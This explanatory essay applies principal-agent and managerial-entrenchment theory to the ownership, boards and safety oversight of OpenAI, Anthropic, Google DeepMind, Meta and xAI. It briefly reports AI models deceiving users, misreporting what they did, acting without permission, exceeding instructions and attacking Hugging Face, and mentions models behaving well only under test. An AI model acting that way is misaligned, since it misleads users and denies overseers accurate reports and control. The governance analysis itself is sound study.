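# Managerial entrenchment and agency theory applied to frontier AI developers

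## Who owns and who runs the frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each has shareholders who supply capital, directors who are legally responsible for the company, and executives who run it day to day. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a guardian body to protect the company's stated mission, which is a nonprofit at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic. Economists study such arrangements using principal-agent theory. An agent acts and makes decisions on behalf of a principal, and the theory concerns what the principal can do when the agent wants something different.

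At these companies, a body can have the legal right to dismiss an executive but be unable to use it. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he returned, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board had formal authority, which is the legal right to make a decision, but lacked real authority, which is effective control over that decision. Charters and share classes settle only formal authority, but we need to know who holds it to tell whether they have lost real authority.

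### Owners, managers and agency costs

Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, wrote the classic account of the problem in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They examined the 200 largest American companies outside finance and found that, in many of them, shares had become so widely scattered that nobody owned enough to direct the business. They classed 44 percent as controlled by their own managers. Someone with a thousandth of the shares gets a thousandth of any improvement that closer supervision brings but bears the whole cost of supervising, so most shareholders sign whatever voting form the management sends them. The managers therefore in effect choose the directors who are supposed to supervise them.

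Berle and Means also described companies in which a group with less than half of the capital kept a majority of the votes through a "legal device" such as non-voting stock. This category fits several AI developers in 2026 better than the category of companies with scattered shareholders.

In their 1976 article "Theory of the Firm", Michael Jensen and William Meckling analyzed the conflict between owners and managers in terms of agency costs. They defined these as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on giving assurances (bonding), and the residual loss, which is the harm to the principal from decisions that still depart from the principal's interest.

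A manager who owns 10 percent of a company may want a project that will cost the company $1 million, earn nothing, and bring her prestige she values at $300,000. If she owned the whole company, she would bear the full cost and refuse. With a tenth of the shares, she bears only $100,000, so she goes ahead, and the other shareholders lose $900,000. Audits costing them $50,000, and outside certification that she buys for $20,000 to reassure them, might limit the project's cost to $200,000. The other shareholders would then lose $180,000 on the project, and agency costs would total $250,000, the sum of the audits, the certification and that remaining loss. Stricter audits might eliminate the loss, but if they cost another $200,000, sensible shareholders would accept some departure from their wishes instead.

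Jensen and Meckling also showed that a founder who sells stock bears the expected cost of waste, because investors who foresee it offer less for the shares. The founder therefore has a reason to volunteer for audits and restrictions. This is an important argument for leaving governance to private bargaining, but it covers only losses that fall on people who buy shares. That limit matters a great deal for AI, because if a company's decision harms the public, the harm need not reduce what the founder receives for the shares.

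### What contracts leave open

A principal can't avoid these problems by writing a contract that tells the agent what to do in every circumstance, because some circumstances are impossible to foresee and others are too hard to describe in terms that a court could check. The people who drafted OpenAI's founding documents in 2015 could commit it to benefiting humanity, but they could hardly have listed the test results that should stop the launch of a particular model a decade later.

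Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's "The Costs and Benefits of Ownership" (1986) builds a theory of ownership on this gap. It separates specific rights, which a contract assigns, from residual control rights, which cover every decision about an asset that the contract leaves open, and it defines ownership as holding the residual rights. Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990, when they argued that an asset's owner can exclude other people from it and so gains power over those whose work depends on it. The owner of an AI developer can cut a researcher off from the computing cluster and the trained models, but a researcher who leaves takes their knowledge with them.

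Anthropic's largest commercial partners illustrate the difference between specific and residual rights. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6 percent of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4 percent after the November 2026 listing, excluding the extra shares that the underwriters could buy. Suppliers have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw financing, which delivery milestones release payments, and what happens if rent goes unpaid. These terms may give a supplier leverage, though Zinner notes that their existence is not evidence that anyone has used them to press the company. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no vote on general matters, so neither company can vote on questions that no contract covers, such as whether to hold back a finished model.

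It is not entirely clear who decides that question. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on such matters. Where a company's documents don't assign the decision, corporate law leaves it with the board, and in practice with the executives to whom the board has delegated the business. OpenAI has a written procedure in which an internal group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a designated alternative then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release.

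### What shareholders, directors and executives may do

Shareholders of an American company elect the directors and can usually remove them. They vote on mergers and most changes to the charter, and they can sue on the company's behalf if directors breach their duties, but they cannot give the chief executive orders. Directors act as a group, normally by majority vote. They hire and dismiss the chief executive, and they owe the company duties of loyalty and care. Executives get their authority from the board, which delegates nearly all ordinary business to them. A shareholder who wants a new chief executive must therefore persuade a majority of the directors or replace them.

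A guardian body that takes the shareholders' place also influences management mainly indirectly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's prospectus gives its trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees therefore influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

AI developers have altered this chain with four legal forms.

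A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders and may not distribute profits. Its directors usually choose their own successors, and state attorneys general police its use of charitable assets. A nonprofit parent elects the directors of the business below it, as shareholders do in an ordinary company. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes such an arrangement, in which the OpenAI Foundation controls a for-profit business that dates from 2019. The Foundation owns only 26 percent of that business, so its control rests on special rights to appoint directors. OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) protects those rights through charter limits on creating other stock that votes for directors, with an exception for certain shares issued in acquisitions.

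A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's business take this form. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, gives its public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity in the long term. The form protects directors who turn down a profitable course for the sake of the mission, but does little to compel them to do so. OpenAI's version is stricter on paper. According to the *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, attorneys general required OpenAI to write the charitable mission into the company's charter as its public benefit, and the directors must consider only that mission on questions of safety and security.

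Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, meaning that its trustees serve a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. It has five trustee seats, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes terms designed to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no claim on profits but gives it the power to elect directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents this arrangement as the company's main innovation, since the benefit corporation form lets directors weigh the mission and the trust adds a voter with a reason to choose directors who will do so.

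Dual-class shares give some holders more votes than others for the same investment, and often keep founders in control after a company goes public. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did. Anthropic's version is an extreme case of Berle and Means's legal device. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1 percent of the general vote but no economic rights, and new stock cannot dilute that vote.

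### Formal control in late 2026

Google DeepMind and xAI are parts of larger companies, so their parent companies formally control them. Alphabet owns all of Google DeepMind. SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk founded and runs, acquired xAI effective February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026).

| Developer | Who elects the board | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who holds the votes |
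|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes every director of the company | The company's board, which the Foundation can replace | The Foundation, in the choice of directors; it has 26% of the equity |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; the general shareholder vote elects three | The board | The founders' company has 50.1% of the general vote and holders of Class A shares 49.9%; the trust votes separately for its four seats |
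| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board | Alphabet's management can replace the head of DeepMind; Alphabet's board can replace Alphabet's chief executive | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, have a majority between them through shares with ten votes each |
| Meta | Shareholders, in a vote that Mark Zuckerberg controls | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg has a majority through shares with ten votes each |
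| xAI (SpaceX) | Holders of Class B shares elect a majority; Class A and Class B together elect the rest | For SpaceX's chief executive, only a vote of the Class B shares | Musk has about 82% |

Musk's control is the clearest case. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later version of the prospectus, put his voting power after the offering at 82.4 percent, or 82.3 percent if the underwriters bought all the extra shares they were allowed to. Fortune (2026) reported that his economic stake before the offering was much smaller, at 42 percent. It also reported on a letter from fund overseers, who objected that Musk could be removed from his post only if he voted for it himself. In January 2026 the board granted him a billion restricted Class B shares, which he can vote before he fully owns them. They become fully his only if the company reaches a series of market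 values and establishes a colony of at least a million people on Mars.

The boards of SpaceX and Anthropic do not closely fit the textbook model, in which a board is separate from management and judges it. Both firms are "controlled companies" under Nasdaq's rules because one person or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq exempts such companies from several requirements for independent directors, and SpaceX told investors that it would use the exemption for the committee that handles pay and nominations. Executives also chair both boards, Musk at SpaceX and Daniela Amodei at Anthropic. She is Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

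Anthropic's trust has the right to fill a majority of the board, but its directors were not a majority in early October 2026, before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the charter as it stood then. One of the trust's four seats had been vacant since a director resigned in May, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The charter let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. A conflict would presumably have barred him from breaking a tie over his own dismissal, but on most other questions he could decide the vote if the two groups split, until the trust filled the seat.

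The founders' majority is also conditional. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust will run the company once enough founders have left. On that reading, the balance shown in the table's row for Anthropic could change as founders leave.

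### Where the standard model fits badly

Jensen and Meckling's principal is a person with money at stake, who notices losses and has a reason to prevent them. A mission needs someone to act for it, and the people it is supposed to benefit are badly placed to do so. Members of the public cannot vote for Anthropic's or OpenAI's directors, or sue them as beneficiaries. Under Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations, which governs both companies, directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of their interest in the stated benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests, and only if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Investors are therefore the most able to sue, and they are more likely to complain that the company gave up too much profit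 than too little. OpenAI's nonprofit is also subject to oversight by attorneys general, who can act for the public when a charity strays from its purpose.

Guardian bodies exist to fill this gap, but they add another layer of agency, because the trustees or nonprofit directors are themselves agents whom somebody would have to monitor. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and Frazier called the reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Keeping trustees free of any financial interest removes a motive to favor profit over the mission, but it also removes the ordinary shareholder's motive for vigilance, since a trustee who fails to notice a bad decision loses no money. The design therefore has to rely on conscience and reputation instead of the self-interest that Jensen and Meckling relied on.

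The OpenAI Foundation has a large financial interest in the company. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it also has a warrant for further shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. This interest is not improper, since more profit means more money for charitable work, but it means the Foundation would bear part of the financial loss if it used its power to slow the company down. Many people also sit on both the Foundation's and the company's boards, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, whose joint appointments the Foundation announced. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and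 attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

Damage to the mission is also hard to measure. Shareholders can compare profits with forecasts and with competitors' profits, but trustees have no comparable figure for the damage done by a rushed release, especially if the feared harm is unlikely or many years away. Jensen argued in a 2001 article on stakeholder theory that managers who must serve several aims, with no rule for trading one against another, are accountable for none of them, because they can defend almost any decision by pointing to an aim it served. This is a serious objection to the public benefit corporation. But his remedy, a single aim of maximizing the company's long-run value, leaves out most of the harm that AI might do to people who own no shares, and that harm was the reason for the unusual legal forms.

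The textbook model also assumes one principal, or many who all want a higher return. Anthropic's executives answer to a board that trustees and founders elect separately, and they depend on suppliers with their own contracts and on public investors who want the shares to rise. If the executives propose to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous and the investors think is overdue, each group can claim to represent an interest that the directors must legally weigh. Executives in that position may face more pressure than those with a single owner, but they may also have more freedom, since they can often find support in one group for a plan that another dislikes.

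## How control passes from boards to the people with the information

Even directors who agree about what they want may approve whatever the chief executive proposes. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained this by differences in information. A principal can always overrule a subordinate, but she will usually hold back if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things, because her own choice might turn out worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the principal keeps all her formal authority.

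### The model

Aghion and Tirole's model has a principal and an agent, such as a board and a manager, who can carry out one of several projects or none. The projects look alike at first, and for each party, at least one would be very bad, so a party that knows nothing about them would rather do nothing than pick one at random.

The board and the manager then investigate separately. The board has probability E of learning what every project would yield, and otherwise learns nothing. The manager has probability e of learning the same facts. Each chooses how hard to look, and more effort raises the probability. A board that has learned the payoffs picks its favorite project, whatever the manager recommends. If only the manager has learned them, she proposes her own favorite and the board approves, because on average the proposal is worth more to it than doing nothing. If neither has learned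 anything, no project goes ahead.

Let B be the board's benefit from its favorite project and b the manager's benefit from hers, which might consist of prestige, new skills or better career prospects. Their interests partly overlap. The board can expect a fraction α of B from the manager's favorite, and the manager can expect a fraction β of b from the board's. Aghion and Tirole call these fractions congruence parameters. In the simplest version only two projects are worth considering, and α and β both equal the probability that the two sides favor the same one. The payoffs are:

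Board: EB + (1 − E)eαB − G(E)

Manager: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

In the board's payoff, EB is the value from cases where the board knows enough to choose for itself. (1 − E)eαB is the value from cases where only the manager knows enough, so the board approves her proposal and gets a fraction α of what it could have had. The payoff then subtracts G(E), the time and attention the board spends investigating, which rises steeply as E approaches 1. The manager gets βb when the board chooses and all of b when she does, minus g(e) for the effort of her own work. Her pay is fixed in the basic model, so the board can't use a bonus to get her to propose what it would prefer.

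Each side does best by raising its effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. The first-order conditions express this:

Board: (1 − αe)B = G′(E)

Manager: (1 − E)b = g′(e)

The left-hand sides are the gains from a slightly better chance of learning the payoffs, and the right-hand sides are the costs. A board that learns the payoffs gains B but gives up the αeB it could have expected from leaving the decision to the manager, so it investigates less when the manager works hard or shares its aims. The manager's knowledge benefits her only if the board stays ignorant, which happens with probability 1 − E, so she has less reason to search for projects when the board investigates more.

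### A numerical example

Suppose that B = b = 1, α = β = 0.5, and investigating costs the board kE²/2 and the manager e²/2. A larger k makes it harder for the board to learn about the company's projects. The conditions become 1 − 0.5e = kE and 1 − E = e, so E = 1/(2k − 1).

| | k = 4 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Board learns the payoffs and chooses (E) | 1/7, or 14% | 1/3, or 33% |
| Manager learns the payoffs (e) | 6/7, or 86% | 2/3, or 67% |
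| Manager's choice prevails, (1 − E)e | 73% | 44% |
| No project goes ahead, (1 − E)(1 − e) | 12% | 22% |
| Board's payoff | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Manager's payoff | 0.44 | 0.39 |

At k = 4, the manager gets her way about 73 percent of the time, although the board always has the right to overrule her. Half of her choices are also the board's favorites, so about 37 percent of the time she gets a project that the board would have rejected. Halving the board's costs, to k = 2, reduces the second figure to 22 percent.

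Yet the board is slightly worse off at k = 2. If the manager had kept working as hard as before, making information easier to get would have raised the board's payoff to 0.51. But she puts in less effort because she knows the board is now more likely to overrule her, and the two sides more often end up with no project. The board would like to promise to interfere less, but nobody would believe it once information is easy to get. Other numbers can give the opposite result, and Aghion and Tirole describe the effect on the principal as ambiguous. They also find that a company does best when its senior people have somewhat more subordinates than they can properly supervise, because an overloaded boss can credibly promise to leave people alone.

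This finding is awkward for anyone who wants better-informed boards, but it applies poorly to safety. In the basic model, approving the manager's favorite project never hurts the board on average. A board that thinks a release might do grave damage cannot rely on that. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case where one of the projects would harm the principal. Even an uninformed principal can then refuse approval until the agent produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. The evidence must be "hard", meaning that she can verify it, because the agent could give a mere assurance even if it were false.

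The loss of initiative also occurs only in work where someone has to discover what is worth doing. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement, and closer checks make people behave better. A board that asks whether staff ran the required tests before a release is doing ordinary monitoring. If it also tried to pick the company's research directions, it could discourage the people who come up with them. A patient board can limit this effect by building a reputation for intervening only on important matters, which for a guardian body with a safety mission would naturally be safety matters.

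### Why directors of AI companies know less

Most directors are part-time. Surveys by the National Association of Corporate Directors put the work at roughly 250 hours a year, about an eighth of a full-time job, and many directors run other organizations. The material is also difficult. A director reading a safety report on a new AI model has to judge whether the testers brought out everything the model could do, and whether it behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested. In the formal model, limited time and difficult material both mean a high k.

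At large parent companies, directors are also overloaded. Alphabet's directors oversee search, advertising and cloud computing as well as Google DeepMind, and SpaceX's oversee rockets and satellites as well as xAI. The overload changes little at SpaceX, because the chief executive also controls the votes. Sharing a task among many directors can reduce scrutiny too. Like scattered shareholders, principals who split the benefit of an investigation tend to leave the work to one another. Aghion and Tirole show that, with costs like those in the example, the group as a whole then learns less.

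Time pressure has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the principal starts investigating only when a proposal arrives, and every week of study uses up part of the product's commercial life. The shorter that life is, the sooner she approves the proposal without having learned anything. Frontier models have short commercial lives because competitors soon release better ones. In April 2025, the technology site The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A manager who expects objections may gain by proposing a project late, though the delay might make the board suspicious.

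Executives also decide much of what directors hear. Suppose the manager has information that would make the board's investigation easier. Aghion and Tirole show that she will share it only if β is greater than e, meaning she expects more from the board's choice than from trying to make her own. In the example, β is 0.5 and e is 6/7, so she keeps quiet, which she can do without lying by leaving an item off the agenda. Telling the board enough to halve k would reduce her payoff from 0.44 to 0.39.

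There is some evidence that directors' access to information matters as much as their independence. In "When Are Outside Directors Effective?" (2010), Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied American companies that had to add outside directors under rules introduced after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the business and got worse where this was difficult. Because the rules forced the change, the result is more convincing than a comparison of companies that chose their own boards. The study concerns financial performance, not safety, but frontier AI developers are surely among the companies that outsiders find hard to understand.

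### What OpenAI's directors were not told

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was a director of OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, said on *The TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024 that nobody told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that directors learned of it on Twitter. She also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund run under the company's name, and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

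Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey describes two incidents involving OpenAI's safety processes in her 2025 biography of Altman. In late 2022, Altman told the board that a safety panel shared by OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The independent directors learned of the test from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Toner could check Altman's claim about the approvals by asking for the paperwork, but the directors had no reason to ask about a test they didn't know had happened.

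OpenAI disputed the importance of these complaints. Its chair, Bret Taylor, responded to the podcast by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers. In *The Economist*, Taylor and his fellow director Larry Summers wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. They added that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model already available for more than eight months. The company said separately that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it.

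These replies do not contradict Toner's account of what the directors knew. WilmerHale's conclusion concerned the reasons for the dismissal, and ChatGPT's modest origins help explain why an executive might have thought the launch too minor to report. But an executive who decides what is too minor to report has some control over what the board discusses, and in this case that kept the directors from discussing the most important product launch in the company's history.

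The independent directors got further information from people below the chief executive. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and also a director, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct at their request, drawing heavily on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The board then used its formal authority to remove Altman, as one would expect from Aghion and Tirole's model. His return within days is harder to explain with the model, in which a principal who knows what she wants always gets it.

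### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to Zeff (2026) in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The decision appears to be a success for oversight. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

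OpenAI's own researchers therefore supplied the evidence, but who made the decision is not public. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) and *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) both reported Jain's explanation and attributed the decision only to the company. If Astra followed the procedure in the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the executives probably decided, since they approve or reject the internal safety group's recommendations. It is also not known whether the directors saw the test results beforehand or influenced the outcome.

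The case is therefore weak evidence about whether the board has real authority. The executives may have wanted to wait for reasons of their own. Beaumont notes that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and that Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown. Releasing a more deceptive model then could have harmed the business as well as safety. Alternatively, the executives may have had no independent view of the tests and accepted what the researchers told them, in which case real authority would lie further down the company. Or they may have expected the board's committee to object. Aghion and Tirole warn against measuring authority by how often superiors overrule people, because subordinates drop proposals they expect to fail. A better test would be a release the executives wanted and the directors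 opposed.

OpenAI shelved a model only days or weeks before its planned launch, even though it was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. This counts against the idea that people with inside information will always use it to get products out.

OpenAI had already been tightening its rules. After an incident in which its AI systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted one on August 28 under new safety and security requirements. For GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, OpenAI had also introduced an alignment evaluation that could block the model from internal use.

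On the day it confirmed the shelving, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* required a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The company says its stricter requirements are slowing releases, which at least gives reviewers more time.

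A safety case resembles the remedy in Aghion and Tirole's footnote. If approval depends on evidence that rules out serious harm, an uninformed decision-maker refuses a proposal instead of rubber-stamping it. Whether this helps a board depends on who judges the evidence. If executives both commission the safety case and decide whether it is good enough, the rule may improve their decisions but leave the directors no better informed. Directors who receive the safety case but can't check the tests behind it are still relying on an assurance. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

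Written assessments may also reach directors late. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules, and the risk assessments in it apply to released models and only in some cases to models used internally. A company can do a lot with a model, including building the next one, before anyone outside sees it.

### Getting better information to the board

AI companies generally accept in principle that someone should check their work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, which evaluates AI models, lists plans for both internal and external oversight among the features these policies share.

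Outside evaluators can make a company's evidence harder, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, by checking it themselves. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with the research organizations METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the terms were much narrower than the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. When an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

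OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said that they had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. With that access, assessors could well expose a false claim about a particular safeguard, but they are less likely to find a problem that OpenAI has not asked them to examine, such as the unapproved test in India, which the board discovered only because an employee happened to speak up. A board could address this by choosing the assessors itself, setting their questions and receiving their findings before management does.

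Directors could also have their own staff. In "Board 3.0" (2019), the law professors Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon argued that directors of large public companies have too little information and too few resources to judge strategy, and proposed that some of them serve on a special committee with its own analysts. At an AI developer, even a few engineers with access to test results and training plans could tell directors which questions to ask. The board would need to control the engineers' pay and dismissal, or they would have reason to please the executives. Even then, the engineers would depend on cooperation from hundreds of researchers, and some of the engineers might hope to join the company's research teams later.

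Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argues for a more established arrangement, internal audit, in "Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function", first published in 2023. Internal auditors are employees who assess whether a company's risk management works and who report to the board, usually through its audit committee, rather than to senior management. Schuett uses a model from the auditing profession in which research and product teams manage the risks of their own work, risk specialists advise and challenge them, and auditors check both. He argues that auditors could find safety practices that exist only on paper, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers.

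Schuett describes internal audit as an obvious first step that might not be enough. Auditors are best at checking whether people followed procedure. They could have discovered that a panel had approved one feature instead of three, but they would find it much harder to judge whether the panel should have approved it. But because their work is monitoring in the ordinary sense, it should do little to discourage researchers from taking the initiative.

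The best evidence on reporting lines comes from banks. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had higher stock returns and returns on equity during the 2007–2008 financial crisis than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) found that American bank holding companies with stronger and more independent risk management before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and a lower risk of extreme losses. Cautious banks may have been more likely to give risk officers independence, so their caution may explain some of these results. Banks could also estimate their risks from long records of loan defaults, while an AI developer's risk officer would have to persuade directors to act on dangers that may have no precedent.

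## How executives become costly to remove

Well-informed directors with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive may still keep her because the company would lose too much if she left. Aghion and Tirole's model leaves this out because its principal can overrule the agent without replacing her. Economists call a manager entrenched when she is protected from removal. Legal defenses can protect her, but she can also protect herself by becoming costly to replace.

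### Investments that suit one manager

*Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes how a manager can spend the company's money on assets that are worth more under her than under anyone else. In the model, the manager first chooses an investment. The board allows it, either because directors know too little to judge it or because they like her general strategy, and the company can't recover the money afterwards. She and the board then negotiate her compensation, which includes salary, perquisites and pet projects. The board compares what the company would earn under her with what it would earn under the best available replacement, and she can demand more when the gap is larger.

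Suppose project A would be worth 100 under any manager, while project B would be worth 95 under the incumbent and 80 under the best replacement. Choosing B costs the owners 5. It also creates a gap of 15 that the incumbent can bargain over. If she wins half of it, the owners keep 87.5, a total loss of 12.5, with 5 lost through waste and 7.5 going to her. The board still does better by keeping her, because firing her would leave the owners with 80.

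The result depends on the investment being hard to reverse. If the owners could sell project B's assets for 90, they would never accept less than 90, and only 5 would be left to bargain over.

Giving managers shares, a common remedy for conflicts of interest, works poorly here. A manager who owns a fraction *s* of the stock gets 100*s* from project A and 87.5*s* + 7.5 from project B, so she prefers B unless she owns at least 60 percent of the company.

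In the general version, the manager chooses an amount to invest, I. Let R(I) be the profit that each unit of managerial ability produces, which rises with investment but ever more slowly, and let c be the cost of a unit of investment. The incumbent has ability a₁ and the best replacement has a₂, which is smaller. Before her pay, the company is worth a₁R(I) − cI under the incumbent, so its value is highest where the last unit of investment just covers its cost:

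a₁R′(I) = c

The incumbent does best for herself where

s[a₁R′(I) − c] + (1 − s)k(a₁ − a₂)R′(I) = 0

Here k is the fraction of any increase in the gap that she can win in negotiations. The term multiplied by s is the effect of more investment on her shares, and the rest is the effect on her pay. At the level of investment that maximizes the company's value, the effect on her shares is zero, but more investment would still raise her pay, so she invests more than that. The cost c doesn't affect her pay because the company has already spent the money by the time she negotiates.

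Managers have a reason to favor growth, but only in areas where they are better than their possible replacements. Shleifer and Vishny's example is a railroad executive who upgrades the railroad when shareholders would gain more from a dividend.

Owners can lose even from a good investment. If project B were worth 105 under the incumbent and still 80 under a replacement, she could claim half of the 25 difference, leaving the owners with 92.5. A board that foresees this might turn down a project that would have created value. A binding promise not to use her bargaining power would solve the problem, but she has no way to make one.

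Agreements can entrench a manager, just as physical assets can. An explicit contract stays with the company when she leaves, but an implicit contract relies on trust and may depend on her personal reputation, so the company may lose it when she goes. Shleifer and Vishny mention the film director Steven Spielberg, who threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. They argue that managers will want to keep some agreements implicit even when writing them down would cost nothing.

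A company's share price can jump when its chief executive dies suddenly, even though firing the same person would have hurt shareholders. This may be because a fired executive can take relationships elsewhere, whereas after a death the company probably inherits many of them and no longer has to pay for them.

### Bargaining over the board

A chief executive can also gain protection without distorting any investment. In Hermalin and Weisbach's model (*Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, 1998), nobody knows at first how able she is, and the directors revise their estimate as results come in. They then bargain with her, openly or tacitly, over who will fill board vacancies. She wants directors who will watch her less closely, and her bargaining power comes from how much better she seems than her potential successors. A successful chief executive therefore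 gets a less independent board.

The directors may have good reasons to agree. Suppose that, compared with a replacement, a chief executive either adds 20 to the company's value or subtracts 20, and that monitoring would reveal which. If the two are equally likely, monitoring is worth 10, since half the time it saves the company from a loss of 20. After several good years, the chance that she is a bad choice may have fallen to 10 percent, which makes monitoring worth only 2. It can then make sense for the directors to give up monitoring to keep her happy.

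Relaxing oversight of a successful executive makes sense only for the abilities that her past results reveal. Directors can learn a lot from revenue growth about whether she can run a business, but very little about how she would handle a dangerous model. A board that relaxed its oversight because of commercial success would also give up information about safety.

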